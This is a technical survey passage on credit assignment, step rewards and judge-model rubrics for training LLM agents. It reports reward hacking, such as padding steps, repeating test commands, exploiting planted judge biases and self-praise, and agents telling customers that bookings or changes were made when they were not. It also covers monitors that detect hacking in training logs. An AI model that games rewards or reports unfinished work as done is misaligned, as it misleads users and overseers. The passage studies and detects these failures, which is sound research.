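Each reward so far was a single grade for a finished answer, which is harder to learn from when the attempt is long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. Suppose the coding agent works soundly for 37 turns, overwrites its fix with an old copy of the file at turn 38, and fails the tests when it submits at turn 40. If half of the group's attempts passed, GRPO gives all 40 turns an advantage of −1, including the 37 sound ones. Working out how much each action contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment.

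Failed attempts often contain many good steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains expert labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents. In failed trajectories, the experts labeled about a quarter of the steps correct and useful on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several look-ups, and 64% on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls.

Averaging over many attempts corrects for this only slowly. If a better choice at turn 5 raises the chance of passing from 50% to 52%, a trainer who sees only outcomes needs about 5,000 attempts with each choice before the difference reaches two standard errors. GRPO also compares every turn with the same baseline, the group's average reward from the start of the task. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes this because the chance of success changes during the task. By turn 37 the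 agent above may be 90% likely to pass, so turn 38 deserves more blame than it gets from a comparison with 50%.

Blaming only the last few turns wouldn't work either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Choosing Before Acting* that 95% of failed tool-use trajectories could not be recovered by going back one step, and 76% still could not be recovered by going back four.

### Three things a step reward can measure

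A step reward is a reward for a single turn. It may measure whether the step was correct, the chance of success after it, or the change in that chance. Let $R$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let the state $s$ be everything the agent has seen so far. The chance of success after action $a$ is $Q(s,a)=P(R=1\mid s,a)$. The chance before the action, $V(s)$, is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might choose, and the change is $A=Q-V$. The invented cases below show how these three measures can disagree.

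| Step | Correct? | Chance afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cause of the bug, after an earlier turn destroyed data the task needs | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Edits the wrong file in an easy task, where the tests will expose the error | No | 80% | −10 points |
| Runs a command for a mistaken reason, but its output reveals the cause | No | 70% | +40 points |

In the first row, only a reward for correctness encourages a diagnosis that would be useful in other tasks. In the second row, a reward equal to the chance of success gives a mistake a score of 0.8 because the task was easy.

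The policy gradient weights each action by $A$, the change in expected outcome from taking it, because this gives the direction that raises the average outcome. But $A$ depends on what the current policy can do next. If the agent can't yet finish a certain kind of repair, a sound first step towards it will appear worthless.

Correctness avoids that problem but is hard to define for agents. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the example of a shopping agent that clicks the wrong button and goes straight back, which does almost no harm. Another agent may have to leave the page it needs before it can log in.

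### Labels from people and from continuations

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made an influential case for step labels, using mathematics problems. Reward models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcomes at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. In that comparison, a large reward model supplied the labels in place of humans, and only reward models were tested, not policies trained on them. Human labels are expensive: Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that PRM800K, the most widely used set, needed 800,000 of them to cover 12,000 problems.

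Monte Carlo continuations estimate the chance of success after a given step without labellers. The trainer returns the environment to its state after that step, lets the agent finish the task several times, and counts the successes. To label a 40-turn trajectory with 16 continuations from each turn, all running to turn 40, the agent must take 12,480 more turns.

The estimates are still rough. At a true chance of 50%, 16 continuations give a standard error of 12.5 points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 17.7 points, which is larger than the change most single turns would make. Xi and colleagues describe a common shortcut that labels a step 1 if any continuation from it succeeds. With 16 continuations, a step with only a 20% chance of success gets that label 97% of the time. Some environments also can't return to an earlier state, for example after the agent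 has sent an email or deleted a file.

### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train a separate model to predict the chance of success after each step, which they call promise, and its change from the step before, which they call progress. With $M_t$ the prediction after step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ its target, the loss for one step is

$$\tfrac12(M_t-\hat Q_t)^2+\big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

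The target for the last step is the outcome. Targets for earlier steps combine the outcome with the model's predictions for the steps in between, a technique called temporal-difference learning. This technique needs only complete attempts, 16 per task in these experiments, and no continuations. Monte Carlo labelling used 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world, and gave slightly worse results.

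Measuring progress as $Q_t-Q_{t-1}$ assumes that the environment is deterministic and gives no reward before the end. If a test server crashes at random after one action, the drop in the chance of success lowers the next action's score.

Most of the experiments used the model to choose actions and not to train the agent. At each turn the agent proposed several actions and the search kept those with the highest scores. With a 3-billion-weight agent and the largest search, success on 100 WebShop tasks was 76.0%, against 54.5% for a model that predicted promise alone and 57.0% for an outcome reward model. On BabyAI the scores were 89.8, 89.1 and 83.7. In a smaller trial of reinforcement learning with PPO, the agent improved more steadily with AgentPRM than with the other reward models. (An unrelated AgentPRM appears in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025).)

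### Step scores from the policy itself

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without training a reward model. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also holds at each step, with $Q$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(s,a)-V(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

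Here $Q$ and $V$ include future KL penalties as well as reward. Oh and colleagues call the right-hand side the progress advantage. If training raised the probability of reading the failing test from 25% to 75%, that action scores $\beta\log 3 \approx 1.10\beta$ and the alternative scores $-1.10\beta$. The formula still holds when the environment responds randomly, because $Q$ averages over the possible responses. Computing the progress advantage takes one pass of each model over the trajectory.

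One test on four agent benchmarks used the score to choose one of eight attempts per task. The average success rate for the model Qwen3.5-9B was 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 67.5% when a task counted as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded. The benefit over a single attempt that always took the most likely token varied by benchmark. On WebShop, the chosen attempts succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 21% for the single attempt. On BFCL the two were equal, and on AgentDojo, a set of general tool-use tasks, the single attempt did better.

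The formula assumes that training reached the optimum and that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model training started from. Outsiders usually can't check either assumption. In a controlled run on the puzzle game Sokoban, the score picked a winning attempt for all 64 test puzzles when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was the true starting model, but improved on random choice by only 4.1 points when it was an earlier checkpoint. Oh and colleagues tested the progress advantage for scoring attempts, not as a training reward. As a reward, it would probably reinforce whatever the earlier training had favoured, including any reward hacks.

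*ATTNSR* (2026) uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Starting from the final step, it traces attention backwards to give each earlier step $k$ a share $p_k$ of the credit, with shares summing to 1. The step reward is

$$s_k=0.25\,C\,(R-\bar R)\,p_k$$

where $\bar R$ is a running average of outcomes and $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how strong, concentrated and consistent the attention is. With $\bar R=0.6$ and $C=0.5$, a success distributes 0.05 among the earlier steps and a failure distributes −0.075. This measures relevance and none of the three quantities in the table. If the last step of a failed attempt attends mostly to the turn that opened the right file, that turn takes most of the blame.

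On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, adding these rewards to PPO raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%, cutting failures from 24 to 8 of 274 tasks. A control that ignored attention and gave later steps larger shares reached 92.3%, but it also lacked the factor $C$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. On ScienceWorld, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and WebShop showed no clear gain. Each method had one training run. The paper also adapted other step rewards to ALFWorld. Rewards from a judge model that graded turns reached 96.7%, solving one task fewer than the attention-based rewards, while AgentPRM reached 92.0%, solving two more than plain PPO.

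### How well models judge steps

Developers need to know how often a judge model is right before using it for step rewards. In Fan and colleagues' labels, a step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is harmful. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects it. Under this rule, the sound diagnosis in the lost task could count as harmful, so whether a step is "correct" depends on the labeling convention. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps.

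Of the 20 models tested, the best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with thinking enabled, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, and the best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, matched it on 68.5%. Their accuracy at finding the first error was lower, at 65.8% and 52.0% respectively. This matters for credit assignment because the first error is often the step responsible for the failure. Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two models and found that both gave +1 too readily and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as positive.

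Even imperfect step labels can help choose between attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was given eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. It chose a correct attempt 56.6% of the time by judging outcomes and 64.2% of the time when it also used step labels. Choosing by the number of positive steps alone gave 50.9%.

Judging each step repeatedly can reduce the errors. In mathematics, Rahman and colleagues compared model labels with their own on 788 steps. A single check matched their labels 76% of the time, and a majority vote over 16 checks matched 89%. As with averaging reward models, voting does not remove errors that the checks share, which may include a tendency to mark steps as positive.

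### Steps taken for the reward

Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 0.1 for each step that looks sound and 1 for finishing the task. A success in ten steps scores 2, while a failure with 40 plausible steps scores 4. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes this as the general problem with repeated bonuses, which can favour long attempts or delay the end of the task.

Rewarding the proportion of good steps encourages a different kind of padding. Rahman and colleagues tried one formula that gives 0.6 for a correct final verdict plus 0.4 times the share of correct steps. A wrong solution with three correct steps out of five earns 0.24. With 15 trivially correct steps added, it earns 0.36. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's training signal comes only from differences like this. Stopping early can also raise the proportion. The weakest model in Fan and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507,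 had a relatively high share of correct steps because it gave up on hard tasks before making more errors.

Models can learn to collect step rewards without getting better at the task. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a judge that rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest, which an agent can satisfy by running the same test command several times. To prevent this, the paper uses a program that gives −1 to each step with a repeated or empty command and never gives a positive reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model in training earned step rewards for critiques that matched human ones. It learned to repeat identical critiques, and its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

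The number of steps can also shrink. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a baseline biased against longer solutions led a model to write everything as one enormous step. The paper mainly proposes valuing a solution by its worst step instead of the sum over its steps, so that padding can't raise the value. With this method, a run still collapsed at training step 365 when the researchers doubled the step rewards, even with a check of final answers included.

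### Why potential differences remove the gain from loops

A potential $\Phi(s)$ is a number that estimates how promising a state is. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, pays the agent for the change in potential between one state and the next:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, at most 1, is the discount on later rewards. Let $\Phi$ be the share of tests that pass, and suppose the coding agent breaks a test and repairs it, moving from 0.5 to 0.4 and back. A trainer who pays only for improvements gives 0.1 per loop, so 20 loops earn 2, more than finishing the task. Potential-based shaping with $\gamma=1$ gives −0.1 and then +0.1, so the loop earns nothing. Over a whole attempt, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

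$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every attempt at the task. The shaping therefore can't change which policy is best, even if $\Phi$ is badly wrong. A loop always nets exactly zero only without discounting, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states this without that condition. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loop above nets $-0.095$.

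The proof needs several conditions. The potential may depend on the state or history, but a bonus for the action itself stops the terms from cancelling, and *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that rewards for patterns of action can change the best policy. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that potentials must be bounded and that the shaping must use the same discount as the agent's objective. The potential may change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). But the sum cancels only if the value used on leaving a state equals the value used on arriving there.

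The standard proof for shaping assumes that the potential is zero at the end, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a trainer instead keeps the final share of passing tests as a bonus, on top of a reward of 1 for passing them all. A patch that always passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9. A riskier patch that passes all ten 30% of the time, and otherwise only two, earns an average of $0.3\times2+0.7\times0.2=0.74$. Training would favour the first patch, which never completes the task. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies shaping to GRPO and finds that the terms cancel to leave a bonus on the final response. This bonus is a nonzero final potential, so the standard proof doesn't cover it.

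If the final potential is set to zero, shaping has no effect in plain GRPO, where every token receives the attempt's total reward. Shaping adds the same constant to each attempt in a group, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping helps only if the trainer credits each turn with the rewards that follow it. With $\gamma=1$ these add up to $R-\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline that changes from turn to turn. If $\Phi$ is the chance of success, each step reward is the change in that chance. When turn 38 cuts the chance from 90% to 5%, its step reward is −0.85, while the sound turns before it have small step rewards.

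*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system using a language model's feedback as a reward should adopt this form or justify departing from it. However, the guarantee applies to the best policy, not to the one that limited training will find. A poor potential can still slow or misdirect learning, and shaping does not correct flaws in the outcome reward. ATTNSR lacks even this guarantee, according to its paper, because its step rewards change the total reward.

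### Whether outcome rewards are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that, in theory, learning from outcomes has no inherent statistical disadvantage if the training data cover enough of the relevant situations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor that grows as $n/\ln n$ for chains of $n$ steps, which is 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100. The results are compatible because the thesis assumes that no step is redundant and counts labelled examples, while the earlier paper counts trajectories. The coverage condition is hard for a language agent to meet because its state includes its whole history, so two long attempts rarely pass through the same states.

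Training on outcomes can also teach a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model that predicts outcomes accurately must learn something about the steps, provided it can't guess the outcome from surface features and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct. The second condition is weaker when agents recover from mistakes, because they can then succeed despite incorrect steps.

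Rahman and colleagues trained a policy on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using a verifier that judged each step and explained its judgment. The reward was only the verifier's final verdict on the whole solution. The policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained by checking answers. This result supports checking solutions step by step more than it supports rewarding each step.

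For agents, the gains on ALFWorld are the best evidence for step rewards. The weak results on WebShop, where attempts were much shorter, fit the idea that step rewards matter more in long tasks, but this remains a hypothesis because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats step-level credit as finer but noisier and mixes it with credit for the whole attempt, in proportions that vary by step. It reports higher average success on both benchmarks than the methods it was compared with. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from attempts that pass through the same state. This is one of several ways to compute advantages for each turn, which trainers also do to counter instability.

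For short tasks with a reliable verifier, step rewards add a source of error for little gain. They can help most when tasks are long and nearly every attempt fails, but then the outcome reward can't correct their flaws, and the step rewards alone determine what the agent learns. Chen and colleagues warn of a related risk in evaluation. If the step scores used to test an agent rely on the same assumptions about progress as its training rewards, both can be wrong in the same way. Checking final outcomes with a method that played no part in the step rewards would expose the error.

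## Judge models and rubrics as rewards

A program can check whether a patch passes its tests, but not whether the next developer will understand it. To reward qualities that a program can't check, trainers often have a judge model grade each output against a rubric. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks such as creative writing and medical advice, but the judge's errors become part of the reward.

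### From verdicts to a number

A judge typically gives a verdict $v_k$ on each criterion, 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. A formula then combines the verdicts, often as a weighted average:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here is an invented rubric for the coding agent, applied to two patches.

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the cause of the bug | 4 | 1 | 0 |
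| Adds a test for the reported case | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the project's style | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the change clearly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

GRPO gives the same advantage to patch A, which works but is untidy, and patch B, which is tidy but broken. To ensure that a working patch always scores higher than a broken one, the trainer has to give the first criterion more weight than all the others combined, and each added criterion raises the weight required. Multiplying the total by the first verdict also works, and gives A 0.5 and B 0. If an output must meet every criterion to earn a reward, both patches get 0 and the policy learns nothing from the difference between them.

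When criteria overlap, they unintentionally give extra weight to whatever they share. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in fact-checking, where a model splits a text into claims and checks each one. In the paper's example, one sentence about the Hong Kong singer and actor Aaron Kwok becomes seven claims, at least four of which describe him as a singer. If that were wrong, the error would count at least four times.

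### What the judge's reasoning adds

A test suite runs the code, so it would distinguish the two patches immediately. A judge that only reads a patch has to predict whether it works. A scalar reward model also only reads the patch, but it computes a score directly, using the standard it learned from its training data. A developer needs new data to change that standard, but can change a judge's standard by editing the rubric.

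A judge usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. It samples its words, so it can give the same work a different score each time. Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the same work repeatedly in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging six independent grades would cut that to about 2 points. This noise matters for GRPO, which can turn a small difference between scores into a full-sized update.

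Developers can read the judge's reasoning to see which criterion decided a grade and check whether the evidence cited for it is in the output. They can also use the reasoning to train another judge.

### Training a proxy on an expert's feedback

Ye and Benton studied tasks where an expert can grade outputs well but can't grade enough of them for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model served as the expert in both cases, so the results don't reflect the disagreements and habits of human experts. The rewards came from a proxy based on the same model as the policy.

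Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Direct training needed around 100,000 expert-graded samples and eventually led to mode collapse, in which outputs become very similar. They chose the cut-off for direct training by hand, so recovering 100% of the gain means matching the policy at that point. Training on a proxy given only the expert's grading prompt recovered 8% of the gain on stories and 39% on plans before over-optimisation set in.

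Their most effective method fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's full grading text, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself. The policy then trained against this proxy for a fixed number of steps. After that, the expert graded new outputs from the latest checkpoint, the proxy trained on those gradings, and the policy resumed training from that checkpoint.

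| Policy and setting | Expert gradings at the start | Steps between refreshes | New gradings per refresh | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Haiku 4.5, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

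For stories, the heavy setting used a third as many expert samples as direct training, and the lighter settings used as few as a twentieth. For plans, achieving the full gain took a tenth as many. The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning the proxy on a small number of gradings made it agree with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning.

The critiques were useful even without the scores. In one variant, the proxy read the expert's critique while grading a story, and Ye and Benton then trained it to produce similar gradings without seeing the critique. They discarded any grading that mentioned the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as did training on the full grading text with the same amount of data.

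Training on scores without critiques worked much worse. Ye and Benton gave the proxy an extra output that predicted the expert's score directly, and trained it on as much data as in the heavy setting. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every iteration. Each refresh restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on the policy's current outputs, but the agreement fell sharply as the policy changed again.

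Ye and Benton attribute this to the scalar proxy being less robust, but they did not test why it is less robust. One plausible reason is that a score doesn't show which features of a story it was based on, so the proxy can fit the scores using features that stop predicting quality once the policy exploits them. The scalar proxy also didn't write any reasoning before scoring, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the expert's words from the benefit of reasoning before grading. Training a proxy that reasons before scoring, but using only the expert's scores, would help separate the two.

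Another method used fewer resources. It left the proxy's weights unchanged and put a rubric in its prompt, which the expert model wrote from about ten graded examples. Every 50 training steps, the expert gave 100 new grades to check whether quality had fallen by more than one standard deviation. If it had, the expert wrote a new rubric. On stories, this method recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert samples, nearly all of it before the first rewrite. On plans, it also recovered about 35%, no better than the original grading prompt. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

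### Estimating robustness before training

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to compare proxies without training a policy on each one. Suppose a training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, $A_{\text{pr}}$:

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying by the expert's reward $R_{\text{exp}}$ and adding over outputs gives the change in the expert's average:

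$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)\big]$$

To estimate the right side, a developer samples outputs from the current policy and has the proxy and the expert grade them. Suppose the expert gives four stories 80, 60, 50 and 30, and the proxy gives them 7, 8, 5 and 4. After subtracting the means, the expert's scores are 25, 5, −5 and −25, and the proxy's are 1, 2, −1 and −2. The average product of the paired scores is 22.5, so a small training step on this proxy should raise the expert's score. Dividing 22.5 by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.79. Ye and Benton averaged this correlation over prompts and found that a clean estimate takes on the order of 1,000 expert-graded samples.

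Among proxies built in similar ways, those with higher initial correlations usually led to better policies. But the method tended to overestimate improvement and often predicted a gain while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest this is partly because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long.

The estimate also covers only the next small step, so a proxy that scores well can still do harm later, as proxy A did in the five-output example. Ye and Benton found a similar limit when they restarted training from the original policy with proxies from different rounds. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the start. Those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy, trained only on the original policy's outputs, did not. The correlation is therefore more useful for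 choosing between similar proxies than for deciding how long to train against one.

### Planting biases in a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training environment in which they plant the bias themselves. One judge grades an answer against its rubric, and a second looks for a chosen feature:

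$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers record both parts. The clean score comes from another language model, so it is still a proxy for quality, although in a small check it differed from human grades by an average of only 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

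The four planted biases favoured particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues tested each one on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, possibly because the policy rarely produced those features there.

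They define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias bonus while true quality stays flat or falls. To find when it starts, they use two measurements, each smoothed over five steps. The first is the average gap between the biased and clean scores. Because the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of the answers earned it. The second is the share of the highest-scoring answers that show the shortcut. The onset is the first step at which both measurements pass their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds, take the most frequent onset step as the reference, and report the range of onset steps as an interval.

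This rule doesn't depend on whether the clean score has stopped rising, so it shows when the shortcut spread more directly than when it did any harm. The second threshold is also easy to pass. An answer counts as high-scoring at 0.99 or above, and an answer with the planted feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that, compared with 0.99 for an answer without it.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset step (interval) |
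|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in the rest during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means good answers were less likely to have it. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and was the last feature the policy discovered. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes a feature more common when it often accompanies good answers, whereas training on the clean score discourages a feature that mostly accompanies bad ones.

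The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that the pattern held when they changed the size of the bonus. But their figures for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 show a higher odds ratio and a much later onset for the VerInstruct format bias than for the HealthBench word bias. These runs used different datasets, so other differences between them may explain the result. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often a feature occurs, and a policy can be rewarded for a feature only when its outputs contain it.

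Once the policy found a bias, it exploited the bias faster when the favoured feature was easier for it to produce. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share of answers with the favoured format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced this format in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

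The damage was sometimes large. Training with the clean judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. In the VerInstruct experiments, the self-praise policy scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after clean training. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which another language model judges the answers, did not show this drop. The self-praise policy scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shared some of the preferences that the policy had learned to exploit.

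### Finding the onset in training logs

Real training runs have no separate clean score, so Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model agent that works from the logs. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step. It compares early and late answers, looks for a possible shortcut, uses Python code to measure how common the shortcut is, and narrows down when it began to spread.

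They compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models. They also tested two simpler monitors that judged a fixed sample of the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 points in training, one with access to the scores and one without. The distances below are in training steps, summed over all runs in which a detector raised an alert.

| Detector | Distance from reference onset | Distance outside the interval | Runs missed |
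|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 300 | 255 | 3 of 6 |

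The best version of RHDA placed the onset inside the reference interval in four runs and at most six steps early in the other two. Most of its 120-step total came from the format run, where the shortcut spread slowly and the interval was 142 steps wide. RHDA was more accurate than Claude Code using the same model, which suggests that the specialised tools and workflow helped. RHDA was less reliable at naming the cause than at locating the onset. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but labelled the problem as growing length.

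All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Two other runs had no hacking and could have provided a first estimate. RHDA has tools for spotting known kinds of shortcut, and the planted biases came from a published list, so it may have more trouble finding unfamiliar ones. The analysis of how hacking develops rests mainly on one small policy model, Qwen3-4B, with one bias planted at a time. Larger models might find a shortcut sooner or exploit it less visibly.

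### Fluent reports of failed work

An agent's final message can describe work the agent never did. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation that checks the database after each conversation. In one, a booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", and the agent told the customer the flight was booked. In another, the agent described the savings from downgrading some seats but never made the change. In the third, the agent promised that a certificate was immediately available, but it had not verified the order. A judge with a generic rubric passed all three with high scores.

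This kind of error is especially harmful in training. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail and the judge passes one of them. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the update makes the false report more likely. If a judge independently passes 17% of failures, it will pass at least one attempt in 77% of such groups, and at 12% it will do so in about 64%.

Quinn and colleagues' method, RubricForge, uses checked outcomes to improve the judge's rubric. The judge first grades trajectories with known outcomes using a generic rubric. A model then reads the cases the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe the evidence the judge missed. After several rounds, the method keeps the version that performs best on separate validation data. The judge then applies this rubric to new trajectories without access to their outcomes. On τ-bench, the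 final rubric included checks for whether the agent had verified the order and carried out the request.

Both judges and the agents used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. On 62 test trajectories from τ-bench, the generic judge passed 9 of the 52 failures, and the judge with the new rubric passed 6. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many. The three airline conversations above account for the whole difference, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.248$). On WebShop, the generic judge passed 23 of the 47 failures, and the judge with the new rubric passed 22.

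Both τ-bench judges also rejected 8 of the 10 successful trajectories. With the new rubric, the judge passed 8 trajectories, 6 of which were failures. An agent trained on those verdicts would mostly learn from failed attempts. Quinn and colleagues argue that the rate at which a judge passes failed trajectories matters most when evaluating agents, but a judge that rejects every trajectory would have a perfect rate and be useless for training. They tested RubricForge only for evaluation, not for training.

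The generic judge did worse when Quinn and colleagues gave it known outcomes in another way, by adding four labelled trajectories to its prompt. It passed 17 of the 52 failures, because the examples made it too likely to pass fluent attempts. So far there is only weak evidence that checked outcomes make judges less likely to pass failures, and the effect depends on how the judge uses them. Where a developer can check the database itself during training, that check is a safer reward than the judge's verdict.

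### Choosing criteria to expose errors

A fixed rubric can't list every way an output might fail, and a policy can learn to satisfy the criteria it does list. Wu and colleagues' method, RLAC, has a second model choose the criterion. This critique model reads each output and proposes one specific flaw, such as a false claim or a test case that the code would fail. An external validator then checks the proposal. If the flaw is real, the critique model wins and the policy loses, and otherwise the reverse. Both models train on the results. (The letter C in RLAC stands for "critic", the paper's name for the critique model.)

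The method treats an output as correct only if it meets every criterion in a set $C$, which may be far too large to list. An output meets them all exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so checking the worst criterion would be enough. The critique model tries to find it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;c\sim\pi_c}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

where $\pi_c$ is the critique model and $R$ is 1 if output $y$ meets criterion $c$. In practice the critique model may miss the worst flaw, and the policy then gets a reward for an incorrect output.

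Wu and colleagues tested RLAC on short biographies, using Wikipedia to check the facts. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% but used 5.7 times as many checks, and training with a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. The gains in programming were smaller. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, RLAC raised the average score on several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 using 2,000 problems. Reinforcement learning on existing tests reached 55.9 using about 22,000.

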